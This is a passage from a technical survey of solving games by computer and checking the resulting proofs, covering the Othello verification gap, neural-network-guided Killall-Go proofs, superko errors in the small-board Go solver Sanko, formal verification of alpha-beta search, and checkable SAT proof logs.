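No independent recheck of the whole 2023 proof appears to have been published. In the weeks after the announcement, both *Othello. Solved* and Yamana cautioned that nobody had independently verified the result. About two years later, in Anger's thread *The Game of Othello is Solved*, also on TalkChess, one programmer asked whether the game was now strongly solved. Nobody there mentioned a recheck, but the exchange was short, so this is weak evidence. Takizawa's 2026 paper does not cite the 2023 proof and offers no new verification of the full-size game.

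Part of a recheck would be easy. Short programs that encode only the rules could confirm that the 2,587 values, if true, force a draw, and that the values of the positions with 36 empty squares imply each hypothesis. Solving those 1.5 billion positions again with a program that shares no code with Edax would take much more computation. If that program were as fast as Edax, it would need about seven weeks on 10,000 cores.

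Verification could probably take less searching. In ernest's thread, syzygy asked why it wasn't enough to show what the proof requires, that a score is at least 0 or at most 0. Takizawa had used the wider range for some borderline positions, and he acknowledged that a verifier could use narrower tests and might search fewer positions.

### A solution to play from and a certificate to check

The 2023 proof is only a weak solution. In 2026 Takizawa defined a stronger goal, semi-strong solving, which also requires the program to exploit its opponent's mistakes. The program always plays a best move, using a fixed rule to choose between equally good ones, while its opponent may play any legal move. The game is semi-strongly solved if, whichever colour the program plays, we know the exact value of every position that can arise this way and the program's best move in each position where it is to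 move. A strong solution would also cover positions that arise only when the program departs from its chosen moves.

The same paper separates two things that a solver can publish. A solution artifact is a stored table that a program can play from, and a proof certificate contains what a third party needs to verify that table. In the four-leaf tree, the solution artifact has to record that A is the best move and is worth 3, and what to do after each reply. It can leave out the reply worth 2 under B, because the program will never play B. The proof certificate has to include that reply, because without it there is no evidence that B isn't better.

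Takizawa counted both parts for Othello on a 6 × 6 board and for Connect Four:

| Game | Positions stored for play | Further positions needed only for checking |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 Othello | 97,252,321 | 42,889,981,900 |
| Connect Four | 342,134,570 | 157,309,404 |

The positions stored for play make up only 0.23 per cent of the total for 6 × 6 Othello, compared with 68.5 per cent for Connect Four. The experiments differ in too many ways to say what explains the gap. The Othello solution records exact score margins, while the Connect Four solution records only wins, draws and losses. The Connect Four experiment also took its move ordering from an existing complete solution, so every first guess was right. The Othello counts exclude the searches that chose which moves to try first, because the certificate does not depend on how the program found those moves.

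The public release for 6 × 6 Othello takes up 138.4 gigabytes and includes data for verification. Yen and colleagues reported a strong solution of the same game in 2014, but Takizawa could find no downloadable data for it.

For the full 8 × 8 game, the 2023 release consists of the modified Edax, the analysis scripts and the raw outputs. That is enough to play from, although Takizawa called it "just above the criteria" for a weak solution. After the first 24 moves, the program has to solve positions as they arise, and a few of them take Edax a lot of computation. The release does not include a certificate that someone could check without repeating the search. Storing one byte for each position Edax searched would take about 1.5 million terabytes, though a certificate could omit searches that did not contribute to the proof.

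Takizawa's definition also allows a certificate to be a program that recomputes the missing steps, rather than a stored log of them. The 2023 outputs could be the basis for such a certificate. But if the program is Edax, a sceptic would have to trust the solver whose results are in question.

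## Killall-Go: a neural network guides the proof

The guesses in the checkers and Othello proofs came from programs written to play well. For Killall-Go, a variant of Go, researchers trained a neural network specifically to guide proofs and kept training it during the proof search.

In Go, two players place black and white stones on the intersections of a grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a block, and the empty points next to a block are its liberties. A player captures a block by occupying its last liberty, and may not fill the last liberty of their own block unless the move also captures opposing stones. In ordinary Go the players compete for territory, but in Killall-Go Black must capture every white stone, and White wins by making a single group safe. To offset Black's harder task, Black places two stones on the first turn of the 7 × 7 game, and then the players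 alternate.

White usually makes a group safe by enclosing two separate empty spaces. Black would have to fill both to capture the group, but a black stone in either space would have no liberties. A group is unconditionally alive if Black could not capture it even by playing any number of moves in a row. Benson's 1976 algorithm recognises such groups without search, so a solver can stop searching when it finds one, with a proved win for White.

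Many Go experts believe that White wins the 7 × 7 game, and *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* still described this as a belief in 2025. So far, researchers have proved wins for White in individual openings.

### Why a strong player guides proofs poorly

AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. Its network gives a probability for each move (the policy) and an estimate of who will win (the value). Its training rewards winning, however long the win takes. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games* that AlphaZero therefore picks any winning move, without favoring the quickest.

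This does not affect the result of a game, but it greatly affects the size of a proof, which must cover every reply. If Black always has ten legal moves, each extra turn for Black multiplies the number of leaves in the proof tree by ten.

Another problem is that AlphaZero learns from games in which both sides play well, while a proof must also cover Black's terrible moves. Most positions in a proof are therefore unlike the ones the network learned from. *Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which adding two meaningless stones to a position made such networks evaluate it completely wrongly.

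### The Proof Cost Network

*AlphaZero-Based Proof Cost Network to Aid Game Solving* (Wu, Shih and colleagues, 2022) keeps AlphaZero's training method but changes what the network learns to predict. The Proof Cost Network estimates the logarithm of the number of positions a search must examine to solve the current position. Using the logarithm lets the network handle both tiny and enormous proofs, because a thousandfold increase in work always adds the same amount to the estimate.

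The network estimates the size of the whole remaining proof from the arrangement of the stones, before the search goes any further. This estimate resembles a proof number, but a proof number counts only the unsettled positions that the search has already found.

In the practice games, White prefers moves with a low estimated cost, and Black prefers moves with a high one to delay White's win. The network learns from these games and then plays new ones. In tests on go-moku and 9 × 9 Killall-Go, solvers solved more problems with the Proof Cost Network than with AlphaZero networks.

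The Killall-Go solver uses the network in a Monte Carlo tree search, which gradually adds positions to a tree. Each round starts at the root and works down, balancing promising moves against rarely tried ones. At the edge of the tree, the search adds a position, gets the network's estimate of the work needed to solve it, and updates the averages on the way back up. The solver records proved positions separately, so a position stays unsolved until the search proves it, even if the network estimates that solving it will take no work.

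For large problems, a manager keeps the top of the tree and sends positions to workers, much as in the checkers proof. If the network's estimate for a position is above a threshold, the manager searches further itself. Otherwise, a worker tries to solve the position, examining at most 100,000 others.

The manager also marks each position as solved as soon as it sends it to a worker, so that it can turn to parts of the proof that still need work. This mark is a guess, but it is usually right, because workers solve about 97 to 99 per cent of these positions. When the worker reports back, the manager replaces the mark with the actual result. But as with the provisional values in checkers, the manager's records belong to the trusted part.

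### Retraining the network during the proof

The 2023 solver by Wu and colleagues adds a trainer that runs alongside the search. The trainer keeps a list of up to 1,000 positions that the manager recently reached without solving them itself. It plays practice games from these positions and produces a new version of the network about every two minutes. The manager and workers switch to each new version immediately. In one opening, the practice games started about 10 moves down the search tree at first and nearly 25 by the end.

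Different parts of the finished proof therefore come from searches with different networks. This doesn't weaken the proof, because no step relies on an estimate. Its branches end in unconditionally alive white groups, which are alive whichever network suggested the moves. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) makes the same point about the Go solver Sanko, which would give the same values whatever the weights of its learned model.

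As the network learns about one part of the tree, it may forget what it learned about another. Wu and colleagues think this is probably an advantage, because the network needs to be accurate only where the search is currently working. The manager's tree stores the results already proved.

The team compared this solver with one that used a fixed network, on 16 openings of three moves each. Both solved all 16. The solver with the fixed network took 11.8 days in total, and the one with the retrained network took 2.8 days. The number of positions searched fell from 62.1 billion to 13.5 billion. Both solvers had nine graphics processors, but the retrained version used one for training, so it had fewer for the search.

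The largest gain was in an opening that took 142,115 seconds with the fixed network and 22,384 with the retrained one. The three openings that the fixed network solved fastest took slightly longer with retraining, because the network had little time to improve. The team reports only one time per solver for each opening, so these small differences may not mean much. It also left out openings that neither solver could finish within a day, so the speedup may not hold for harder ones.

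In one position, for example, White had two winning moves, and the original network gave them probabilities of 0.416 and 0.133. The solver with the fixed network proved the win through the first move after searching 1.63 billion positions. The solver with the updated network started on the same move, but switched to the second as its network improved and proved the win after 136 million positions. Both proofs are correct, but the one through the move that the original network rated higher took about twelve times as many positions.

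More training did not always help. When only the workers received the new networks, one opening took 54,360 seconds, almost three times as long as with the fixed network. When the manager received them too, it took 3,336 seconds. The team also gave the original network extra practice on a particular opening before solving it. This cut the time for one opening from 18,771 seconds to 2,248, but raised it for another from 12,514 to 22,748.

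Learned guidance can speed up solving without a large neural network. *Monte Carlo Game Solver* (Cazenave, 2020) learned move preferences from simulated games and used them to order the moves in an alpha-beta search. On a 7 × 3 board of Nogo, a game in which the first player to capture loses, this cut the solving time from 4,412 seconds to 50.

Improving the trusted part can save even more time. In a position called seki, black and white stones share their last liberties, and whichever player moves there first loses their own stones. White's group is then safe and White has won, but Benson's algorithm doesn't recognise this, so the solver may have to search much deeper to find a win it can prove. Tsai, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Solving 7x7 Killall-Go with Seki Database*, searched about three million small patterns exhaustively and stored the 254,342 that were seki. With this table, the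 solver took 482 seconds to solve an opening it had failed to solve in a day. For two common openings, the savings were only 10 and 18 per cent. Unlike the network, the table has to be right, because the solver accepts its entries as proved wins.

### Dismissing replies with a proof

Most of Black's possible replies have nothing to do with the fight that decides the game. A person can often see this, but a proof must justify leaving them out. The 2021 paper by Shih and colleagues does this with relevance zones. A relevance zone is an area of the board that is enough to guarantee a win. If a position is a win for White, then so is every position with the same stones inside the zone, whatever lies outside it.

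In one of the paper's examples, Black plays at D1 and White answers at E2, which makes a white group unconditionally alive. The zone consists of this group and the spaces it encloses. D1 is outside the zone, so Black's move did nothing to stop White. White could also have played E2 in reply to any other move outside the zone, so the solver can dismiss all of those moves at once.

The solver still has to examine Black's moves inside the zone, at E2, F2 and G1. G1 is illegal, and White has a winning answer to each of the other two. After searching only three legal replies, it has now proved that White wins against all of them. The relevance zone for the original position combines the zones from all three searches.

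Earlier methods often let the defender pass first to see what the attacker was threatening, and used heuristics to decide when this was worth trying. Relevance-zone search can try Black's strongest-looking replies first, as an ordinary search would. After proving a win against one of them, it checks whether that reply was inside the zone.

The argument requires that White can repeat the winning moves wherever the zone looks the same. In Go, stones outside the zone can interfere, for example by providing liberties that prevent a capture. The program therefore enlarges each zone, to the whole board if necessary, until White's moves are sure to remain legal and have the same effect inside it. Shih and colleagues prove that White can then repeat the strategy. The code that enlarges the zones belongs to the trusted part, since a zone that is too small could leave out a reply that refutes White's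 plan.

An AlphaZero-style solver solved none of 20 test problems on the 7 × 7 board without relevance zones and 5 with them. A solver using a network trained to win in fewer moves, an alternative to the Proof Cost Network, solved 3 without zones and all 20 with them.

A program could also skip any reply that its network rates as hopeless, but this would be dangerous. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows why. In one problem, White can save a group by first sacrificing three stones. After White's correct first move, the network rated Black's position at 0.99 on a scale from −1 to 1. The search continued, corrected the estimate to −0.95 and proved that White lives. A program that discarded White's moves when they were rated 0.99 for Black would have missed the solution, and the same mistake about an opponent's reply could produce a false proof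 of a win.

Zones also reduce the work lost when the network guides the search to a poor move. A solver can store the pattern of stones inside each zone and reuse the result wherever the same pattern appears, even if the rest of the board is different. In another problem from the 2025 study, the network directed the search to a move that led to a long solution. A solver with an ordinary transposition table ran about 300,000 simulations on that move before solving the problem with a different one, and searched 373,086 positions in all. The solver that stored zone patterns started with the same poor move, but it could reuse the results from that search and needed only 12,566 positions.

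### Making the zones smaller

A position may have several winning strategies, each with a different relevance zone. Smaller zones are more useful because they let the solver dismiss more replies and match more positions. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* shrinks zones by solving the same position repeatedly. After finding a win, the program looks for another that uses only the points in the first win's zone, with one point excluded. If it finds one, it repeats the process from the smaller zone. If not, it tries excluding a different point, and it gives up after five failures in a row.

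The best way to choose the point was to count how many zones in the current proof contained each point and remove the one with the lowest count. On 10,000 positions from four openings, this reduced the average zone from 26.49 points to 22.77, or 85.95 per cent of its original size. Removing points at random reduced it only to 24.46. Zones of more than 40 points shrank from 44.00 to 36.31 on average, while those of 20 or fewer shrank by about one point.

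A bad choice of point wastes an attempt, but it can't produce a false zone, because the program accepts a smaller zone only with a new proof. The paper doesn't measure how much time the smaller zones would save in a later solve, which matters because shrinking them took about eight attempts per position.

### What a misleading guide can cost

For a simpler kind of search, there is a theorem about how much work bad guidance can cause. Levin tree search looks for a sequence of moves that solves a puzzle with no opponent, such as a sliding-tile puzzle. A policy gives each move a probability, and the probability π of a position is the product of the probabilities of the moves leading to it. If the position is d moves from the start, the algorithm gives it a cost of (d + 1)/π and always expands the available position with the lowest cost, which means generating the positions one move further on.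 Orseau and Lelis (2021), in *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees*, give the bound on the number of positions N that it expands before finding a solution:

N ≤ (d + 1)/π

Here d and π are the depth and probability of the solution. The bound holds because the search expands only positions that cost at most c, the solution's cost. If the last expanded position on a line of play has depth d′ and probability π′, the line up to that position contains d′ + 1 positions, which is at most c × π′. These last positions are on separate branches, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. All the lines together therefore contain at most c positions.

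Suppose a puzzle has ten moves in every position and one solution, ten moves deep. A good policy gives the right move a probability of 0.9 each time. Then π is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349, and the search expands at most 31 positions.

Now suppose the policy is equally good at nine of the moves but gives the right move a probability of only 0.001 at the other. The bound rises to 28,392. If the policy had instead given all ten moves there a probability of 0.1, the bound would have been 283. A single confident mistake can therefore make the bound about a hundred times larger than equal probabilities would. If the policy gives a necessary move a probability of 0, the search may never find the solution, so it also loses completeness.

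Orseau and Lelis prove that for any search algorithm, some trees require at least (d − 2)/π expansions, provided the policy's probabilities add up to 1 at every position. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) finds that the upper bound is tight enough to use as a training target, so that a policy learns directly to reduce search.

The theorem doesn't cover proofs about games, because White needs a good answer to every Black reply, not just a single path. It also doesn't account for the position where both of White's moves won but one had a much larger proof. It does apply to AI systems that search for a chain of reasoning. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) uses Levin tree search with a language model supplying the probability of each next step. The bound limits how long such a search takes to find something that passes the test for a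 solution, but the result is only as reliable as that test.

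## Go on small boards: how the trusted part can fail

The solvers for checkers, Othello and Killall-Go could tolerate bad guesses about where to search. They were more vulnerable to errors in their stored results, because a search that finds a stored result treats it as proved and doesn't examine the position again. This risk is easiest to see in Go on small boards. Under one common rule, a result that was correct when the program stored it can be wrong by the time the program reuses it.

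In October 2026 Kharma and Schintke, of the Zuse Institute Berlin, released Sanko, a df-pn solver built for this rule. It solved 23 boards that nobody had solved before under the rule, including 4 × 7 and 5 × 6. It also solved the 5 × 5 board in 16 minutes with six processor threads. The previous best program took 5.25 hours with six processes, though on a slower computer.

### Why a stored result can become false

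In Go, a player can sometimes capture a single stone and the opponent can capture straight back, which restores the earlier board. The basic ko rule bans the immediate recapture so that the players can't repeat this forever. Longer cycles are also possible, so some rule sets use positional superko, which bans any stone placement that recreates a board from earlier in the game. Players may always pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player's score is then the number of their stones on the board plus the number of empty points that only their stones surround.

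Under superko, two games can reach the same board with the same player to move, yet a move may be legal in one and illegal in the other. A transposition table that identifies positions only by the board and the player to move treats these two cases as the same. Researchers call this the graph-history interaction problem.

*A General Solution to the Graph History Interaction Problem* (Kishimoto and Müller, 2004) gives a small example of the problem. Suppose a line of play passes through position E and reaches H, where the opponent's only move leads back to E. The rule against repetition bans that move, so the first player wins, and the program stores H as a win. Another line of play reaches H without passing through E. Here the opponent may move to E, and the first player loses. But the program looks up H and wrongly returns the stored win.

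This is often tolerable in programs that only play games. Campbell (1985), in *The Graph-History Interaction*, quotes the programmers of Chess 4.5, who knew they were ignoring a position's history and decided the effect was small. Campbell also gives a chess position where the history matters. The program first examines a line in which White returns to an earlier position, and stores one of the positions along the way as a draw. It then tries the right first move, reaches the same stored position and reuses the draw result, although White can win from there.

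A program can avoid that mistake by not storing a draw that depends on a repetition. The opposite mistake is harder to prevent. The program may store a value from a line without any repetition and later use it on a line where a repetition would have changed the value. When the program stores the value, nothing indicates that it could be wrong on another line, and Campbell saw no way for a depth-first program to detect the error.

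Kishimoto and Müller measured how often such errors affect a solver. They ran programs that ignored the problem on 200 checkers positions. The df-pn program reported 144 results, and in 18 of them it wrongly reported that the first player could not win. An alpha-beta program was wrong in 8 of 111 cases. In Go, df-pn solved 136 problems and alpha-beta solved 132, and every reported winner was correct. But two of the df-pn proofs and three of the alpha-beta proofs were invalid, so someone who followed them could have lost a winning position.

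### Which proofs Sanko can reuse

One safe remedy is to store a separate result for every history, but then the program can rarely reuse one. When an earlier solver, MIGOS, did this under a similar superko rule, its time to solve the 4 × 4 board rose from 3.3 seconds to 1.1 hours.

Kishimoto and Müller instead had their program replay the winning moves from the stored proof on the new path. If the moves still win against every reply, the program can use the result. This takes little computation, because checking known moves is much easier than finding them. Compared with versions with no fix for the problem, their df-pn program for Go examined 1.5 per cent fewer positions, and their alpha-beta program examined 2.5 per cent more.

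A program can also treat a doubtful proof as a guess. *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards* (van der Werf and Winands, 2009) explains that MIGOS II does this with proofs it originally found further from the starting position. It replaces the proven value with a very high or very low estimate, which helps it decide what to search first, but it must prove the result again. An error in the stored proof therefore need not make the answer wrong.

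Sanko relies on a theorem about when a stored proof remains valid on a new path. Suppose the program reaches a position it has already proved, but by a new path on which some board Z has occurred. If the winner's strategy needs to create Z, superko now bans a move that the proof depends on, so the proof may fail. If only the loser creates Z, the ban removes a reply that was losing anyway, and the proof still holds. Sanko therefore only needs to compare the earlier boards on the new path with the boards that the winner creates.

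The loser could also gain a move. If superko banned one of the loser's replies because it would have repeated a board on the old path, the proof contains no answer to that reply, which may be legal on the new path. Sanko marks every proof that depended on such a ban and reuses it only if both the position and the complete set of earlier boards are the same. The theorem also requires that, on the new path, the winner has not lost a stone in any territory that the proof awarded to the winner without playing on. Otherwise, superko might ban a move that the winner needs to defend that territory.

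Storing every board that the winner creates would take too much memory, so Sanko stores a compact summary. The summary can include boards that the winner never creates, but it never omits one that the winner does create. An imprecise summary can therefore make Sanko reject a valid proof and repeat the search, but not accept an invalid one. The test takes time proportional to the length of the path, while the time needed to replay a proof grows with the size of the proof.

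### What the guide saves and what reuse saves

Sanko also has a learned guide, though it is much simpler than the neural networks used for Killall-Go. For each new position, a statistical model estimates the probability p that the player to move will win. It uses 14 inputs, such as the number of stones and liberties on each side, and Kharma and Schintke fitted it to positions that Sanko had already solved. Sanko uses p to set the position's starting numbers, in place of the usual 1:

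proof number = 1 + 64 × (−ln p)

disproof number = 1 + 64 × (−ln(1 − p))

If the model gives the player to move a 90 per cent chance of winning, the position starts with a proof number of about 8 and a disproof number of about 148. The search therefore treats a win as much easier to prove than to refute.

Sanko keeps both numbers between 1 and 2⁴⁰, so the model can't produce the 0 or infinity that marks a position as settled, and its weights can't change the result.

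On 64 test positions from three board sizes, Sanko needed 4.7 times as many expansions (calls of the search procedure on a position) with uniform starting numbers as with the model. Reusing proofs saved far more on the 3 × 7 board. Sanko solved that board in 112 million expansions, but needed 664 billion, about 6,000 times as many, when it could reuse a result only for the same position with the same set of earlier boards. Both versions found the same value.

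The two savings come from different tests, and the saving from reuse is measured against an especially weak baseline. Kharma and Schintke did not test a version of Sanko that replays proofs as Kishimoto and Müller's programs do, which would presumably have recovered much of the loss. Still, Sanko gets more of its speed from reuse than from its guide, and the code that decides which proofs to reuse has to be correct.

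### Facts about Go that superko makes false

Superko also undermines knowledge that earlier solvers could safely treat as proved. Benson's algorithm, which the Killall-Go solvers use to recognise safe groups, still correctly identifies blocks that the opponent can never capture. But a solver that counts points may also award the owner the surrounding territory, including any enemy stones trapped inside. That award can be wrong under superko, because the owner has to capture those stones and the rule may ban the necessary move.

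The rule for ending the game can cause a similar error. Kharma and Schintke give a 3 × 3 position in which Black has just passed and White receives 4.5 points for moving second. Benson's analysis gives Black all nine points, because Black could capture everything if play continued. But White can pass too, which ends the game with three points each on the board, so White wins by 4.5 points. Sanko therefore uses a stricter version of the analysis and never applies it directly after the owner of the territory has passed.

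Players also learn never to fill their own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive. Skipping such moves saves time, but on the 1 × 12 board it makes the search miss a win. In one proof, Black fills an eye on move 31 and White immediately captures three stones. This changes which boards can recur later, and Black needs that change to win. Sanko can skip eye-filling moves only for the player whose win it is trying to prove. If the search fails, Sanko reports the result as unknown, and Kharma and Schintke run it again without skipping any moves. They found the win on the 1 × 12 board this way.

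### Deliberate errors

To find out how much damage wrong entries do, Kharma and Schintke built versions of Sanko that made mistakes on purpose. While solving test positions, these versions occasionally accepted a proof from another path that the normal program would have rejected, or reversed the winner of a stored proof.

The experiment introduced 90,883 errors in about 23,000 solves. None of the 62,260 wrongly reused proofs changed a result, and one of the 28,623 reversed winners did. At 95 per cent confidence, a wrongly reused proof has at most about a 1 in 20,000 chance of changing the result, and a reversed winner at most about 1 in 6,000.

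Some of the reused proofs were probably valid anyway, since Sanko's test rejects some good ones. A reversed winner is a more serious error, but even that rarely mattered. The checkers team had argued that random errors seldom reach the start of the game, and these measurements support that argument in Sanko's case.

*A Tricky Position For Chess Programs*, an undated page on a University at Buffalo website, describes an error that does reach the root. Some chess programs overwrite table entries and so can retrieve the value of a different position. As in checkers, the players' alternative moves usually stop such errors from reaching the root. But the page's example is an endgame with long forcing lines, in which Black has to find ten difficult moves in a row to survive. Chess programs usually evaluate it correctly, but with particular table settings they wrongly show a winning advantage for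 White.

The low rates in Sanko's experiment also depend on the errors being scattered. Kishimoto and Müller's programs always ignored history, and in checkers up to one result in eight was wrong. The games and programs differ, but the comparison suggests that a bug that causes the same mistake everywhere could do far more damage than occasional random faults. Sanko's experiment also counted only changed results, so it would have missed a proof that had the right winner but contained a losing move, like the five invalid Go proofs that Kishimoto and Müller found.

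The experiment provides little evidence about deliberate errors. Random reversals hit a decisive entry only once in 28,623 attempts, but a saboteur who could read the proof could target one directly, as in checkers.

Even a calculation of the chance of accidental errors can fail if the errors have a pattern. A program can recognise a set of earlier boards by turning each board into a number and combining the numbers. A common method gives every stone on every point a random string of bits and combines a board's strings with XOR, an operation in which two identical strings cancel out. Suppose one history contains a board with stones at points 1 and 2 and a board with stones at points 3 and 4. A different history contains a board with stones at 1 and 3 and a board with stones at 2 and 4. If the program also combines the boards' numbers with XOR, both histories produce the same number, whatever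 random strings it uses. Sanko removes this pattern by scrambling each board's number before combining them.

Kharma and Schintke took that precaution and used two separate 64-bit numbers for each history. They put the probability that an accidental match made any of their reported values wrong at no more than 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Hardware errors are a much larger risk. One manufacturer's design target for undetected processor errors corresponds to a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ for a 20-hour run.

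Neither figure accounts for bugs. To check for them, Kharma and Schintke compared Sanko with slower programs that reuse results only when the histories match. One set of tests solved 28,033 positions on large boards, and another compared results for 7,538 small positions with an exhaustive search. They found no disagreements. These tests are good evidence against common bugs, but they come from the same project as the solver and can't cover every position in a proof.

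Kharma and Schintke released the source code and the exact command for every run, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the runs. But if Sanko has a bug, a second run may well produce the same error. Sanko doesn't produce a certificate that a separate program could check, and it is still an open problem how to write one for proofs that depend on the history of the game.

### Two correct values for the same board

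Human analysts once believed that Black, who moves first, could win by 4 points on the 4 × 7 board. In 2009, van der Werf and Winands reported that Black can capture everything and win by 28. The analysts had missed a key move. Sanko then found that Black wins by only 12.

Neither program had made a mistake. MIGOS II used the basic ko rule, with special rules for passes and longer cycles that made a position's value depend less on the moves that led to it. Sanko used positional superko. Both teams described their rules as Chinese. Van der Werf and Winands had formalised the official rules using the examples in the section for referees, while Kharma and Schintke took the written ban on repeated boards literally.

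To find where the difference matters, Kharma and Schintke replayed the 31-move line that the 2009 paper gave as best play. Every move is also legal under superko, and Black still captures everything at the end. They then solved positions backward from the end of the line. On move 26, White plays at A2 and loses the whole board. Under superko, White can play at G2 instead and lose by only 3 points.

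If Black then tries to kill White's large group, the fight ends with White capturing a stone at A1. Recapturing at once would recreate an earlier board, and any other stone Black placed would leave Black's own group with a single liberty. Black therefore passes, White passes too, and the game ends with the white group still on the board.

Under the MIGOS rules, Black's pass lifts the ban on recapturing, and two passes do not end the game at that point. After White passes, Black can therefore recapture and win everything. Under superko, Black does better by leaving the published line earlier, and can then win by 12.

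Van der Werf and Winands knew that superko could save a group in this way. They had described the danger on the 3 × 7 board, where Black can avoid it and the value is 21 under both sets of rules. They also tried other rule settings whenever they suspected that a detail might affect a result. Except on 2 × 2, the two values agree on every other board that has a value under both sets of rules, so someone who checked several boards could easily conclude that the choice of rules didn't matter.

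The specification of a solved game, the exact statement that the proof establishes, has to include these details. Even a perfect checker for the MIGOS II proof would have confirmed that the 4 × 7 board is worth 28 points, which is the wrong answer for a reader who wanted the value under superko.

### Proving that a search algorithm is correct

Testing a solver can reveal errors but can't show that there are none. In *Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms* (2025), Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering used Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks whether a program meets its specification. They studied alpha-beta search with a depth limit and a transposition table, the combination that many game-playing programs use.

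They first had to decide what a correct answer would be. Suppose a program searches two moves ahead and finds a position in the table that it has already searched four moves deep. If it uses the stored value, its answer may match neither a two-move search nor a four-move search, because only part of the tree goes that deep.

Wesselink and colleagues therefore call an answer correct if it is right for at least one suitable tree, which they call a witness. The witness must include everything up to the required depth. It may go deeper in some places, but wherever it continues from a position, it must include all the legal moves. If the value of this tree lies between alpha and beta, the answer must equal it. Otherwise, the answer must be a valid bound on that value. This rules out answers a program gets by including one convenient move and leaving out the rest.

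They then examined two versions of the algorithm that differ mainly in how they use a stored bound. The version on Wikipedia uses a bound only if it settles the current search immediately. A version that Marsland published in 1986 also uses the bound to narrow the range between alpha and beta before continuing the search.

Dafny verified a proof that the Wikipedia version always returns a correct answer. The program and its proof take up about 850 lines, and Dafny checks them in about four seconds. The attempt to prove Marsland's version correct failed at a point that helped the team construct a counterexample.

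In the counterexample, the program searches a position two moves deep, with alpha at 0 and beta at 5. The first player has two moves. After one, the opponent can hold the score to 0. After the other, the opponent has replies worth 2 and 1 and would choose 1. The correct value at this depth is therefore 1. The table also contains a lower bound of 3 for the position, from an earlier search four moves deep.

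The Wikipedia version can't stop at the stored bound of 3, because 3 is less than 5, so it ignores the bound, searches both moves and returns 1. Marsland's version raises alpha from 0 to 3. When it reaches the reply worth 2, it skips the reply worth 1, because this move can no longer beat 3, and returns 2. Only two trees here satisfy the definition of a witness, and their values are 1 and 4, so neither supports the answer of 2. The same thing can happen in a complete search that starts with an empty table, and the program then labels the final 2 as exact.

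Marsland's version fails the definition of correctness that Wesselink and colleagues use, but they don't conclude that it is a bad algorithm for playing games, and they leave open whether another useful definition would fit it. The counterexample depends on the depth limit. The 3 came from a search that looked further ahead, where the position has a different value. If every search ran to the end of the game, all the stored bounds for a position would refer to the same value, and a valid bound could safely narrow the range. Earlier work had verified an algorithm with a transposition table for searches without a depth limit.

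The Dafny proof leaves out the part of the table that stores good moves to try first, because the order of moves can't affect whether a value is correct. It also allows the table to lose or replace entries, as long as every remaining entry is valid. A programmer can therefore change how moves are ordered or which entries are kept without redoing the proof.

The proof assumes that no position can recur and that two positions count as the same only if they have the same possible continuations. A real program usually recognises a position by a number computed from the board, so two different positions can share a table entry by accident. Under superko, even identical boards can have different continuations. A program could follow the verified algorithm exactly and still return a false result if its table treated such positions as the same.

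## Satisfiability solvers and AI mathematics: proofs checked by a separate program

Sanko's values for small Go boards come without a certificate, so a sceptic has to trust the solver or write another solver. Modern satisfiability solvers have largely avoided this problem by writing a log of their reasoning alongside each answer, which a much simpler program can check without repeating the search. Even if the solver has bugs or a language model wrote it, an answer that passes the check is right as long as the checker is correct. The proof language Lean allows mathematical proofs to be checked in the same way, including the long proofs that AI systems now produce.

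### How a satisfiability solver uses guesses

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause is a list of variables or negated variables (¬a means that a is false). The formula is true when every clause has at least one true entry. Engineers turn questions about chip designs, software bugs and package dependencies into such formulas.

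If a solver finds an assignment that satisfies the formula, anyone can check it by plugging in the values. The answer "unsatisfiable" is harder to trust, because it rules out every possible assignment, and a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ of them.

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses a value for one variable and follows the consequences through unit propagation. If all the entries in a clause but one are false, the last one must be true. If propagation makes every entry in some clause false, the solver works out which guesses caused the conflict, adds a new clause that rules out that combination, and undoes one or more guesses.

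Heuristics choose the next variable to guess, typically one involved in recent conflicts. They also decide when to restart, dropping the current guesses but keeping the learned clauses. Since a solver can learn millions of clauses and each one slows it down, another heuristic picks which to delete. Bad choices can add days to the search, but they can't make a satisfiable formula look unsatisfiable, because a learned clause follows from the formula whatever the solver guessed, and deleting one only removes a restriction.

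### A proof log for four clauses

Take a formula with two variables and four clauses:

1. a or b
2. a or ¬b
3. ¬a or b
4. ¬a or ¬b

If the solver guesses that a is false, clause 1 forces b to be true and clause 2 forces b to be false, so the solver learns the clause "a". With a true, clauses 3 and 4 conflict in the same way. The solver has no guesses left to undo, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

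The log is usually in DRAT format, where the variables a and b are written as 1 and 2, a minus sign marks negation, and each line ends with a 0.

| Line in the log | Meaning | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | Add the clause "a" | Assumes that a is false, finds that clauses 1 and 2 conflict, and accepts the line |
| d 1 2 0 | Delete clause 1 | Deletes it without a test |
| 0 | Add the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy | Sets a to true, finds that clauses 3 and 4 conflict, and accepts the proof |

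The log doesn't mention the guess that a is false, and the checker doesn't need to know about it.

Some techniques add clauses that don't follow from the formula, such as a clause that picks one of two mirror-image solutions. DRAT allows this if the new clause can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) describes the test for a new clause C whose first entry is x. For every clause D that contains ¬x, the checker combines C with the rest of D, assumes that every entry in the combined clause is false, and propagates. C passes if this leads to a conflict each time.

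Adding C is safe because any assignment that satisfies the formula but not C can be made to satisfy both by switching x to true. The switch makes C true and could only break clauses that contain ¬x, and the test has shown that each of those has another true entry.

Without clause 4, the example is satisfiable, because setting both variables to true satisfies the other three clauses. If a faulty solver reports "unsatisfiable" and logs the clause "¬a", the checker sets a to true, derives b from clause 3 and finds no conflict. The second test also fails, on clause 2, so the checker rejects the line.

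### The Pythagorean triples proof

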